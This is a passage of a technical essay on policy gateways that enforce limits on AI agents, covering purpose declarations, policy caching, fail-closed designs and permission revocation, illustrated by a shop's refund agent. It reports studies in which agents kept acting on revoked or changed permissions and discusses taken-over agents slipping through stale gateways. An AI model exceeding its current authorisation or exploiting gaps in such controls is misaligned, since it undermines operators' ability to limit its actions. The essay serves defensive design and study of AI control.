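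Muruaga also lets whoever starts a session declare what it is for. The declaration can narrow the permitted resources and actions but can't add to them. It can grant access only by lifting a ban on combining two actions, and only if it explicitly authorises both. Muruaga limits the risk by fixing these exceptions before the session starts, so that the model can't change them. Even so, the person who writes the declaration needs to be as trustworthy as the person who wrote the ban. The shop shouldn't generate the declaration from a customer's opening message, because a customer could then lift the ban on emailing someone outside the shop after reading orders.

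### When an agent's calls don't match its declaration

Suppose the log shows the refund agent requesting refunds of $240, $260 and $280 in one morning, all above its declared limit but below the ceiling. The calls would look the same whether customers had manipulated the agent or the developers had raised the limit in the prompt without updating the declaration.

Muruaga's gateway has three settings for calls outside a session's declared purpose: refuse them, allow them with more detailed logging, or allow them and flag the deviation. The agent can't change the setting. Muruaga suggests that operators can start with a lenient setting while their declarations are incomplete and tighten it later.

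An operator can also choose a response for each type of mismatch. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's description with what the tool does when it runs, and records discrepancies such as undeclared network connections. The policy receives these as facts and determines whether to reject the tool, restrict it, issue a warning or block the call. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, requires human confirmation or policy approval for actions with outside effects, partly because no analysis of an agent's code can rule out every mismatch in advance.

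Refusing is the better choice for the refund agent, because the money will be gone by the time someone reads an alert. An alert may be enough when an agent unexpectedly reads harmless data, since a refusal would interrupt useful work. Repeated refusals should also raise an alert, so that someone can check whether the agent or its declaration is wrong.

Refusing calls when there is a mismatch can prevent errors even if nobody knows what caused the mismatch. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends test calls to confirm that a tool is still the one the operator accepted. In an experiment on 16 benchmark tasks, the check reduced the number of corrupted results agents received from 93 to 20. It refused 102 calls, but none in the harmless comparison condition.

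If the agent has changed, someone should review it and register it again. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes requiring new authorisation when an agent's model, tools or permissions change, but not when the conversation does. By that standard, the refund agent's new tool for issuing discount codes should trigger a review, but an odd request from a customer shouldn't. Tool servers need similar treatment. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed security extension to MCP, recommends monitoring servers after admission because a server can pass its admission check with a read-only tool and later advertise one that makes changes.

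The gateway shouldn't automatically update the agent policy to match the calls it observes. If it did, an attacker who could make the agent request $240 often enough would raise the agent's limit.

### Objections to central control

Central policy writers often lack the knowledge that a rule depends on. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and identified 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the system or its files. Of these rules, 26.4% contained everything needed to check them, 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task. Among rules that involve several events, such as running tests before saving a change, 95% required knowledge of the project or the task.

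The refund limit needs much less context than a coding rule, so the problem may be smaller for a shop. Zheng and colleagues address the problem by letting the agent write additional rules for itself. Their system enforces rules in the operating system and loads the higher-authority rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them. An attacker who takes over the agent can remove the agent's own rules, but the higher-authority rules still apply.

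This works when local knowledge calls for a stricter rule, but not when it justifies an exception. Suppose a $700 sofa arrives broken and everyone involved agrees the customer should get a refund. No agent policy can lift the $500 ceiling, and in OBPE a later approval can't override the owner's denial. The finance manager has to anticipate such cases and write her rule so that refunds above $500 wait for approval.

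Central control also lets one wrong rule affect every agent. If the manager sets the ceiling at $50 by mistake, no agent in the shop can issue a larger refund. If she sets it at $5,000, every agent without a narrower limit of its own can refund that much. The refund agent's own policy would still limit it to $200, but an agent's policy can't raise a ceiling that is too low. Millstone and colleagues recommend naming an owner for each description of a back-end system, releasing the description together with the policy that depends on it, and keeping a way to restore the previous version.

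Separate checks don't prevent mistakes either. Dunbar, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment Scenarios and Gap Analysis for AI Agent Gateway* that if each vendor's agents implement their own access control, work is duplicated and the policies become inconsistent over time. A mistake in a central check does more damage at once, but it is easier to find and correct.

The gateway is also a single point of failure. Muruaga's design depends on the gateway being the only route to the back-end systems, so if it stops, every agent behind it stops too. Copies of the gateway and cached policy reduce this risk but add some complexity. Dunbar and colleagues accept that small deployments may not need a gateway. For example, one agent that calls a known partner with an access token can work well without one.

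Whoever writes the ceiling gains power over everyone who uses an agent. The gateway's logs can also show how individual employees work. Millstone and colleagues recommend that only designated data stewards set the owner policy, that other people review it, and that those affected can contest mistakes. They also want logs kept out of employment decisions. These are rules for the organisation, and the gateway's software can't enforce them on managers. The back-end systems should also keep their own permission checks, as Muruaga's design assumes, so that controlling the gateway doesn't give anyone unlimited access.

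### Federation between gateways

Another objection is that organisations whose agents work together may have no common authority. The shop's finance manager, for example, can't set policy for the courier. Dunbar and colleagues conclude that no gateway can enforce policy beyond its own domain.

One answer is federated governance, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as an arrangement in which several organisations deploy agents under a common framework and none of them governs the whole system. The organisations may share message formats, identity systems and monitoring, but each can still run its own gateway and write its own policy.

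Dunbar and colleagues describe how this might work in the network of UnionPay, a Chinese payments company. Before a company sells shares to the public, its sponsor has to verify bank records held at many banks. The sponsor's agent would send its requests through UnionPay's gateway to a gateway at each bank. The bank's gateway would check the evidence of authorisation under its own policy, using keys the bank trusts, rather than accept the sending gateway's approval as proof. A request therefore succeeds only if both sides allow it, so the combined policy is again the meet of the two. Nobody needs authority over both sides.

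Approvals that permit only one use are harder to share. Suppose an agent's task moves from one gateway to another while an approved payment is waiting. If both gateways hold a copy of the approval, both could release the payment. Dunbar and colleagues want the old gateway to lose the ability to use the approval before the new one gains it. If the gateways can't establish which of them holds it, neither should proceed. Dunbar and colleagues examined several existing protocols and found none that provides this behaviour by itself.

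The Internet-Draft also reports finding no standard for exchanging information between agent gateways, so organisations have to build each connection themselves. An Internet-Draft is a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. The August 2026 version of this one lists its security considerations as "TBD".

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a prototype of part of such a system. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can certify only that organisation's agents, with no shared authority above them. The authority also records the model, tools and prompt the organisation has approved for each agent. When an outside agent sends a request, the receiving organisation compares this record with a signed report of what the agent is currently running. If the courier had replaced its agent's model without approval,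 the shop could refuse the agent's request even though the agent's certificate was still valid.

Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations and ran attacks between two of them. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84% across 14 scenarios. Requests from an agent with a substituted model always succeeded without checks, but the comparison with the approved record stopped every one. The checks added about 0.17 ms per request.

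The simulation was simpler than the design. It compared the running configuration with the approved one inside a single program, without signed reports from a separate organisation, so it doesn't show whether an outside organisation could falsify its report. It also checked an agent's configuration only when a request first entered the federation. If the courier's agent passed the request on to a subcontractor's agent, nobody would check the subcontractor's configuration.

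## How the gateway fetches and caches policy

The policy store holds the finance manager's $500 refund ceiling and the refund agent's own $200 limit, but the gateway normally checks refunds against a cached copy. The copy makes decisions fast and lets refunds continue when the store is down. However, if the manager lowers the ceiling to $150, the gateway keeps approving $180 refunds until it next fetches the policy.

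### What the gateway fetches

The operator's rules may change only a few times a month. The data they refer to, such as the list of customers the shop has flagged for fraud, may change every hour. The gateway also needs each agent's registered record, which contains its identity, tools and agent policy. This record changes when the developers release a new version. Today's refund total changes with every refund, so the gateway should read it each time it makes a decision.

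*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for language-model traffic that receives its rules, the registry's access data and a snapshot of the organisation in a single bundle. A new rule about night-shift managers would therefore arrive with the list of those managers. A gateway that fetches the two separately may apply the new rule to the old list for a while, and an engineer who inspects either file will find no error in it.

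### Queries, polling and pushed updates

| Method | Delay added to a call | Load on the store | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query on every call | A network round trip | One request per call | Almost none |
| Polling | None | One request per gateway per interval | Up to the interval, plus download time |
| Pushed updates | None | One message per gateway per change | Network delay, or no limit if a message gets lost |

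Suppose the shop runs four gateways that together handle 10,000 calls a day. Querying the policy store on every call takes 10,000 requests a day. If each gateway instead polls the store every 15 seconds, that takes about 23,000 requests, and nearly all of them find no change. Polling would still take 23,000 requests at a million calls a day. For a small shop, the benefits of polling are that no call has to wait for the store and refunds can continue while the store is down, rather than a lower load.

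Muruaga's decision times don't show how much time querying on every call adds, because they exclude network trips and the time to fetch policy from a remote decision point.

Pushed updates reach gateways sooner, but the store has to confirm that they arrived. *ARACDE* (2026), a system that adds Cedar rules to databases, does this for every policy change. It checks the new policy, locks out other changes, applies the policy and sends every registered database a message to discard its cached decisions. It then waits for each database to acknowledge the message, and rolls back the whole change if any of them doesn't.

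This keeps the databases consistent, but in the shop it would let one broken gateway stop the manager from lowering a limit. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before publishing changes that widen permissions, but lets changes that narrow them take effect immediately, with people notified afterwards. The shop could similarly require every gateway's acknowledgement before raising a limit. When lowering one, it could apply the change wherever possible and cut off any gateway that doesn't respond.

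If the gateway runs on the same machine as the agent, it can watch the policy file for changes. In a test of *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, someone added a rule to the file during a live session, and AgentWall refused a matching call without a restart. The file is in the user's home directory, so an agent that can write there might change its own rules unless something else prevents it.

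### Open Policy Agent's bundles

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the rule evaluator in the InfoQ build, usually gets its policy by polling a server for bundles, as OPA's *Bundles* describes. A bundle is a compressed archive of rules and data, and almost any web server can host one.

1. An engineer builds the bundle, signs it and uploads it.
2. OPA requests the bundle and includes the ETag, a label for the version it last activated.
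3. If the label still matches, the server replies "304 Not Modified". Otherwise it sends the new bundle.
4. OPA checks the signature, the list of files and a hash of each file.
5. If every check passes, OPA replaces its old rules and data and enforces the new ones immediately.
6. OPA saves a copy to disk if the operator has turned this on.

In the documentation's example, OPA waits 10 to 20 seconds between polls. The manager's new ceiling would therefore take up to 20 seconds to reach a gateway, or about 8 seconds on average if the waits are spread evenly over that range, plus the download time.

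The operator can shorten this delay with long polling, in which the server holds OPA's request open and responds as soon as it has an update. If nothing changes before a timeout, the server returns "304 Not Modified" and OPA sends a new request. OPA falls back to ordinary polling if the server doesn't support long polling, so an operator who depends on the shorter delay should confirm that long polling works.

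Servers can also send delta bundles, which patch the data without resending everything. They can't change rules, they don't support signatures, and OPA doesn't save them to disk. If the shop flags a fraudulent customer in a delta bundle and OPA restarts while the bundle server is down, the copy OPA loads from disk won't include the flag. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes erases all of OPA's data. A rule that allows refunds to anyone not on the fraud list would then allow them to flagged customers too.

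OPA's signature check has a gap that matters for staleness. The signature can include the time of signing, but OPA doesn't use it for verification. A properly signed bundle from last month, with last month's limits, therefore passes. The shop can close most of this gap by putting an expiry time in the bundle's data and testing it in the rule:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
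  input.amount_cents > 0
  input.amount_cents <= 15000
  time.now_ns() < data.policy_expires_ns
}
```

The signature covers the data file, so nobody can extend the expiry without the signing key. If the data disappears, the last condition fails and OPA refuses the refund. The shop would have to sign a fresh bundle every few minutes even when the rules haven't changed, and every gateway would download it in full.

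### A Cedar gateway with a 30-second refresh

The gateway in Agentic Community's *Policy Enforcement* evaluates each request against Cedar policies and, in the sample configuration, reloads them every 30 seconds, so a policy change can take about that long to apply. At 10,000 calls a day, about three calls arrive in that time, so the delay would rarely affect the shop's refunds, but an agent stuck in a loop could make hundreds of calls.

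The sample configuration is a bigger concern than the interval. With no policies loaded, the gateway refuses every request that isn't exempt from checking. But it can also load "seed" policies at start-up, and the sample seed permits every agent to do everything, so an engineer who copies it loses that safe default.

The exempt paths include those for managing policy, so Cedar rules can't stop an agent from reaching them. The operator needs another control, such as a network rule, to block agents from these paths.

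### Caching decisions

OPA and the Cedar gateway keep a copy of the rules and evaluate them for each call. A gateway can also store the decision and reuse it when the same call is repeated. This saves more work but is easier to get wrong, because a stored "allow" contains none of the facts that justified it.

Fatmi (2026) describes Faramesh, a control layer that authorises an agent's actions before they run. Faramesh treats a decision as a function *d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*) of the action *A* in a standard form, the policy *P* and the relevant state *S*. A cached decision is valid only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged.

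Suppose the agent refunds $150 on order A-1042 and then sends the same request again. The action and the policy haven't changed, but the state has, because the order already has $150 in refunds. A second refund would bring the total to $300, above the agent's $200 limit, but a gateway that matched cached decisions by action alone would approve it. Refund decisions are therefore hardly worth caching, since each approved refund changes the state that the next decision depends on.

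Fatmi also permits cached decisions to be "eventually consistent" if the gateway checks them against a hash of the action. That hash doesn't include the policy version, so this check alone would still allow $180 refunds after the ceiling fell to $150. Implementers should use the stricter condition.

Caching decisions would save little time for ordinary rules. In Fatmi's own measurements on one workstation, evaluating the policy took a median of 0.94 ms out of 2.24 ms for the whole decision. The gateway would still have to convert the call to a standard form to look it up, and write a log entry.

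Caching saves much more when a language model makes the decision. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which checks the system calls of coding agents, uses a model to decide unfamiliar requests and caches the decisions. It reuses them only within one run of one task, because access that is justified for installing a system utility may not be justified for documenting a code change. Some approvals cover a whole group of resources, such as everything in a folder, but a stored refusal of a specific request takes precedence. Reusing a decision is still correct only if it stays valid for the rest of the run.

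### What the cache key must contain

A gateway looks up a stored decision by its key, a string built from details of the call. Any detail that can affect the decision must be in the key, unless the gateway has another way to discard old entries.

| Part of the key | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Tenant (the organisation the agent belongs to) | One shop's approval serves another shop's agent |
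| Agent | The finance agent's approval serves the refund agent |
| Customer, from the login session | One customer's approval opens an order for another |
| Tool and all arguments | An approval for $20 serves a request for $240 |
| Policy version | An approval for $180 outlives the $500 ceiling |
| Version of the relevant state | A second refund on the same order passes |

Suppose one company runs a gateway for a lamp shop and a bookshop. Both have an agent called `refund-agent` and an order numbered A-1042, but the bookshop's refund limit is $50. The lamp shop's agent refunds $150, and the gateway stores "allow" under `refund-agent/issue_refund/A-1042/15000`. If the bookshop's agent then sends the same request, the gateway finds that entry and approves a refund of three times the bookshop's limit. Faramesh prevents this by keeping each tenant's policies and state separate and forbidding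 decisions for one tenant from depending on another's.

*ARACDE* builds the key for its MySQL cache from the user, resource, action and time, but not the policy version. This is safe only if the messages that clear the cache arrive, so *ARACDE* waits for acknowledgements.

Including the policy version in a cached decision helps only if the gateway compares it with the current version. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a cache that a self-improving coding agent wrote for Casbin, an authorisation library. Each stored decision carried an epoch, a number that rises when policy changes. The program compared this epoch with another number in the same cache and never fetched the current epoch. After a change to a role's permissions, the two numbers still matched, so the program kept treating the old permission as valid.

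The gateway therefore needs the current number from outside its own cache. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a version service publishes the current epoch to every enforcement point, which can then reject actions that carry an older one. The design uses a separate mechanism for changes that happen after the gateway reads the epoch but before the action takes effect.

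*Matoi* (2026) states in a table caption, "A cache hit is not an authorization decision". For example, a gateway can reuse the result of verifying a signature because the signed bytes don't change, but it still has to check that the signer's key is currently valid. Matching values can also mislead, because a revoked permission and a reissued one may look identical.

Rejecting out-of-date calls doesn't ensure that agents complete the work the current policy allows. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) changed the policy while agents were working. Agents that acted on the cached version broke the current policy in 120 of 240 runs. The test forced the change, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. When agents reread the policy before proposing an action, only one run broke it, and all 120 newly authorised actions went ahead. In a separate comparison, agents submitted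 proposals made under the old policy to a version check. None of the 120 actions that the new policy authorised went ahead, even when agents could revise a proposal once. The check also required a record of the action's lineage, so it could refuse an action that the policy allowed. For the shop, this suggests updating the agent's prompt when the limit falls. Otherwise the agent may keep promising customers $180 and having its calls refused.

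### The "new enemy" problem

A short refresh interval doesn't prevent one kind of error. Suppose the refund agent can read a customer's case file:

1. At 10:00:00, the manager removes the agent from the file's list of readers.
2. At 10:00:05, she asks a colleague to add notes from a fraud investigation, and he does.
3. At 10:00:10, the agent requests the file through a gateway that last fetched permissions at 09:59:55.

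The gateway lets the agent read notes written after the agent lost access. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar* (2019). The Zanzibar system stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and Photos. It holds more than two trillion access lists, copied to data centres around the world. Reading the latest list for every check would require slow requests between continents.

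Zanzibar uses consistency tokens, called zookies, to avoid most of those trips. When the colleague saves the notes, the file service sends Zanzibar a request to confirm that he is allowed to. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token that encodes the time. The file service stores the token with the notes and sends it to Zanzibar whenever someone asks to read them. Zanzibar can then use any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the token.

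If the notes have timestamp *T*<sub>c</sub>, a check must use permissions from some time *T* ≥ *T*<sub>c</sub>. The manager removed the agent before the colleague wrote the notes, so *T*<sub>removal</sub> < *T*<sub>c</sub> ≤ *T*, and the check must take the removal into account. This works only if a cause always gets an earlier timestamp than its effect, even when people coordinate by telephone. Google's Spanner database provides this ordering, but ordinary server clocks may not.

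The token protects only the new notes. A request for an older version of the file carries an older token, so the agent might still read what it could read before. But the approach is fast because Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues report that 95% of checks took less than 10 ms and that availability stayed above 99.999% over three years.

The shop could apply the same idea to policy versions. If lowering the ceiling creates version 43, the support system could mark every later case "version 43 or newer", and a gateway with version 42 would have to fetch the new policy before deciding. The agent shouldn't supply the version number. Zanzibar also uses the latest permissions whenever someone wants to change content, which suggests a simpler arrangement for the shop. The gateway could query the policy store for each refund and use its cached copy for order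 lookups.

### When the gateway has no current policy

A gateway that can't get a valid, current policy can fail closed, fail open, or keep using the last good copy until it reaches an age limit.

| Problem | Fail closed | Fail open | Last good copy with an age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy at start-up | No refunds until the first fetch | Refunds of any size | Refunds resume if the copy on disk is recent |
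| Missing agent record | The agent can't act | The agent acts without its own limit | The agent keeps its limit, even if someone removed it on purpose |
| Corrupt update | One bad file stops all refunds | One bad file removes all limits | The previous limits stay in force |
| Return of an old version | Refunds stop until someone investigates | Old limits apply again | The newer version stays in force |
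| Unreachable store | Refunds stop during the outage | Refunds go unchecked | Refunds continue for a time, then stop |

At start-up, the gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* doesn't serve requests if its first bundle fails to compile. OPA can start from its copy on disk, but its documentation describes no maximum age for that copy, so the shop would need an expiry test like the one above. OPA also doesn't guarantee the order in which it loads multiple bundles, so if the finance manager's ceiling loads before the agent policies, the refund agent may briefly have a $500 limit. The gateway should accept calls only after every bundle has loaded.

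A missing record can easily make a gateway fail open, even if nobody chose that behaviour. *AEGIS* (2026), which adds limits on resource use to an MCP gateway, looks up a stored description of each tool before it applies a policy. If the cache has no description, the gateway treats the call as out of scope and skips the policy check. A language model writes the descriptions at set-up, so a tool added later could go unchecked until the operator repeats that step. *aiAuthZ*, by contrast, denies by default any call to a tool that the policy doesn't mention. The gateway should also distinguish a store that doesn't respond from one that returns "no such agent". Using the last good copy is reasonable when the store doesn't respond, but after a "no such agent" response it could reactivate an agent that the shop has shut down.

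Keeping the last good copy is the best response to a corrupt update, since both alternatives let anyone who can damage a file cause serious harm. When a signature check fails, OPA keeps the last good copy and reports the failure. Someone has to read that report, because if the damaged update was the one that lowered the ceiling from $500 to $150, the gateway will keep allowing $500 and otherwise appear healthy.

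An attacker or a restored backup may replace the current policy bundle with an older one. An ETag shows that the bundle has changed, but not whether it is newer, so the gateway needs version numbers that only increase and should keep the highest one across restarts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* has the operator restore old rules by republishing them with a new epoch and then revoking anything issued under the faulty one. Lowering the minimum epoch instead would make other revoked permissions valid again.

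Designs differ most in how they handle an unreachable policy store. The design in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) suspends new calls during a tool registry outage. Faramesh denies or defers a call if it can't reach a decision, and did so in all 200 of Fatmi's tests with timeouts or an emergency stop. OPA keeps using its active bundle. For the shop, a cached policy with an age limit is probably the best compromise. The cache lets refunds continue during a two-minute outage, and the age limit stops an attacker who can block the gateway's connection to the store from keeping an old policy in force indefinitely.

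The age of a cached policy should count from the last time the policy store confirmed it, because a rule written in March may still be current. The maximum age can vary by tool. The shop might accept policy up to a day old for `get_order` but only up to fifteen minutes old for `issue_refund`. The finance manager should choose the maximum age for `issue_refund`, since it determines how long the gateway can keep applying an old refund limit after she lowers it.

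### Configured and applied policy

The manager sees "$150" in the policy editor as soon as she saves it, but this doesn't show what the gateways are enforcing. Zhao, Pang and Zhang (2026), in *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model*, separate the configured policy, which records what the operator wants, from the applied policy, which records what is in force. Their document is an Internet-Draft dated 6 July 2026. It is a work in progress, so the terms may change. It requires gateways to report one of six statuses:

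| Status | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Pending | The manager has saved the $150 ceiling, but no gateway has confirmed it |
| Active | All four gateways enforce it |
| Partially active | Three enforce it and one doesn't |
| Stale | The agent has reconnected, and the gateway still has its old connection details |
| Failed | The gateways couldn't apply the rule |
| Withdrawn | The manager has removed the rule |

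"Stale" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and refers only to the information that links an agent to its connection. A gateway that never received the $150 ceiling could therefore still report its $500 policy as active. The manager needs to compare each gateway's policy version with the store's to detect this. The draft recommends reporting a version but doesn't require it.

When a policy fails, the gateway must give a reason, such as an unreachable enforcement point or a conflict between policies. The draft recommends that gateways support failing closed for access-control policies if an agent's connection details are missing or stale. For resource-control policies, it lets the operator choose degraded operation. The $1,000 daily limit could be classed as resource control, but the shop should treat it as access control because money refunded by mistake may be hard to recover. The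 recommendation doesn't cover a gateway that has lost contact with the policy store.

The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* already reports the saved and enforced revisions separately, so an administrator can tell when a change is live. The timing matters because a new usage rule there applies to the whole current period, including usage from before the change. If the shop's gateway worked this way and the manager cut the daily limit to $600 after the agent had refunded $790, the agent could refund nothing more until the total fell. The operators of that gateway therefore try new rules without enforcement first, or on a small group.

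## Withdrawing a permission that gateways have cached

A shop can usually wait half a minute for a lower refund limit to take effect. Revoking a permission is more urgent, because someone may have taken control of the agent. Suppose the finance manager discovers a takeover and withdraws the refund agent's permission to issue refunds. If the gateway reloads its policy every 30 seconds and the agent makes 5 calls a second, up to 5 × 30 = 150 calls can still get through. If each call refunds $200 on a different order, the shop could lose up to $30,000. The average loss would be half that, since the manager is equally likely to act at any point between two reloads.

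The $1,000 daily limit would stop the agent after five such refunds, provided the gateway reads the current total for every call. Many permissions have no such limit. For example, the shop hasn't capped how many messages the agent may send, so the agent could still send 150 after losing permission to send them.

### Limits on calls after revocation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the most calls an agent can make after its permission is revoked, under each of four strategies. With pushed invalidation, the authority that grants permissions sends out a message when it withdraws one. With check on use, whoever relies on a permission rechecks it at set intervals while using it. Under the other two strategies, a permission expires after a fixed time or a fixed number of calls.

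In the table, *v* is the agent's call rate, *d* the network delay, *c* the interval between checks, *T* the permission's lifetime and *n* the number of calls it allows. The simulation measures time in abstract ticks. The last column applies the formulas to the refund agent at 5 calls a second, with a 1-second delay, a 10-second check interval, a 30-second lifetime or a 20-call permission.

| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | Simulated settings | Simulated count | Refund agent |
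|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed invalidation | *v* × *d* | 100 × 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Check on use | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 | 55 |
| Expiry by time | *v* × *T* | 100 × 60 | 6,000 | 150 |
| Expiry by number of calls | *n* | 50 | 50 | 20 |

The simulated counts follow largely from the chosen parameters. The agent made exactly 100 calls in every tick, so all ten runs of each strategy gave the same count, and each count equals its formula. Under expiry by time, a lifetime of 6 ticks would have given 600 calls instead of 6,000. The comparison also assumes a network delay of five ticks for pushed invalidation but only one for check on use. With a five-tick delay, check on use would have let through 2,800 calls. Parakhin presents the 120-fold gap between expiry by time (6,000 calls) and expiry by number of calls (50 calls) as the central result, but this gap also depends on the chosen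 parameters.

A call-count limit caps how many calls an agent can make after its permission is revoked, regardless of how fast it makes them. If a permission allows *n* calls and the agent has used *k* of them when the manager revokes it, the agent can make *n* − *k* more calls before it has to request a new permission, which the authority refuses.

Expiry by number of calls can be worse than expiry by time for a slow agent. An agent that makes one call a minute could keep using a 50-call permission for 50 minutes after revocation, whereas a 30-second lifetime would allow it one call at most. In Parakhin's banking simulation, where ten agents each acted in about half of the ticks, expiry by number of calls let through an average of 32.3 calls, and expiry by time let through 29.9. A permission can have both limits and expire when it reaches either one.

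The call-count bound also applies separately to each capability, which is one agent's permission for one kind of action. If the refund agent holds a separate 50-call permission for each of its three tools, it can make 150 calls after revocation. If it has also passed its refund permission to three claims agents with 50 calls each, the four agents can issue 200 refunds between them. Limiting the total would require a shared count. The bound doesn't limit the harm per call either, as Parakhin acknowledges. An attacker with 50 calls left can issue 50 refunds of $200 each, or $10,000 in total.

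Delays in different parts of the system add up. *VERA* (2026), a paper on revocation between agents of different organisations, suggests budgeting for *v*(*T* + δ) stale operations, where δ is the time a revocation takes to spread. If the shop's gateway fetches policy from a copy of the store that runs 10 seconds behind, the refund agent could make 5 × (30 + 10) = 200 stale calls instead of 150.

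### When is a revocation complete?

The limit for pushed invalidation holds only if the message reaches every gateway. Identity systems can send these messages as security events, which are signed notices that a session or permission has ended. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework supports delivery by push or polling. With push, a transmitter sends the event to a receiver, which replies with a success code. With polling, the receiver requests pending events and then acknowledges them. A receiver that serves several gateways must still pass the event on to each of them.

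Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The manager's change is in the policy store |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed event | The event is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged delivery | The transmitter has a success code |
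| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | The event would survive a restart |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the denial and returned a receipt | All four gateways refuse the agent's refunds |
| C5 | No prohibited action has taken effect during a set period | The payment system shows no refunds by the agent |

For a permission *e*, the set *G*(*e*) of gateways that might accept it and an observation period *W*, they define completion as

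Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) ∧ ⋀<sub>*g* ∈ *G*(*e*)</sub> [C4(*g*, *e*) ∧ C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)]

A revocation is complete only when the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has enforced it without any prohibited action taking effect. C1 to C3 are evidence of progress, but they don't count towards completion.

Liu and colleagues prove that evidence up to C3 can't be enough to confirm that a revocation is complete. Two cases can have identical records through C3. In one, every gateway installs the denial. In the other, the receiver can't reach one of its gateways, and that gateway then allows a refund. A program that uses only those records must give the same answer in both cases. If it answers "complete", it is wrong about the case with the refund, and if it doesn't, it can never confirm a successful revocation.

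Gateway receipts alone aren't enough either, because a refund may still have gone through. C5 therefore requires evidence from the system where the action takes effect, independent of the gateway's reply. Eight cases were written to test the monitoring program, and only one was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false positives, treating C4 as completion gave five, and the full rule gave none. The rule's verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls during the chosen period. If the shop has forgotten to list a fifth gateway, the monitor can report completion while that gateway still allows refunds.

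### A test with eight gateways

To test the gap between C3 and C4, Liu and colleagues ran eight gateways on separate machines in three zones of a cloud region. Eight more machines ran the identity server Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that sent the calls and a controller that introduced the fault. Each receiver served four gateways. After Keycloak ended a session, the program sent 225 calls. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway let it through.

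With normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. The researchers then blocked only the traffic from receiver B to its four gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the event, so from Keycloak's side delivery had succeeded. But the event didn't reach the four gateways, so they admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, and all 112 took effect. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways installed the denial and refused all 225 calls. The counts were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a newly built set of machines.

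The topology determined before the test began that 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%, would get through. The researchers had assigned the calls to the gateways in rotation, so 112 went to receiver B's four gateways, which the fault cut off. If the fault had cut off only one gateway, about 28 calls would have got through. The percentage therefore does not show how often such faults occur in practice. The test does show that a revocation can be acknowledged and stored but still have no effect on some gateways.

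Switching to polling wouldn't necessarily repair this fault. Once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak no longer lists it as pending, so a later poll won't return it. Polling did work in a separate test, where a receiver that used it fetched the event and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. The repair has to start with finding which gateways haven't confirmed the revocation. If three of the shop's four gateways have confirmed it, the system should resend it to the fourth or cut that gateway off.

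These calls came from a fixed list, whereas a live agent can react to a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified agent from the MCPMark benchmark, with GPT-4.1 mini as its model. They ran it on ten tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. Under normal enforcement, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateway refused them all. Under the fault, it made 344 more, and the gateway allowed them all, which resulted in 145 changes to files and databases.

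The difference between 31 and 344 calls partly reflects how soon the agent gave up after a refusal, so it doesn't measure how much danger the fault adds. The agent also passed the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs, including those without a revocation. The result is better evidence that a live agent will use a permission a gateway has wrongly kept.

### Agents that act on an old permission

The agent may have its own outdated copy of the policy, for instance in its prompt. This caused the 120 violations in 240 runs of *Deny Without Disabling*, but the test's design largely determined that number. The test reversed the policy in both directions, so the new policy prohibited the action in half of the runs and permitted it in the other half. With the old policy, the agents carried out all 120 prohibited actions and none of the 120 permitted ones.

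The single violation by agents that reread the policy is more informative, because the design didn't force that result. A version check on the reread proposals prevented this violation too, but it refused 37 of the 120 permitted actions.

Agents often don't reread policy on their own. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models on tasks whose prompts stated the authorisation rule. When a permission changed without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma. The shop should therefore notify the agent when it revokes a permission, but it can't rely on the notice for enforcement.

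A gateway can also approve a call moments before the revocation. If the payment system carries out the refund a second later without checking again, the money goes out without a valid permission. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authorisation within the same indivisible operation that makes the action take effect. If one system grants permissions and another carries out the action, the first issues a single-use reservation for that exact action, and the second uses up the reservation as it acts.

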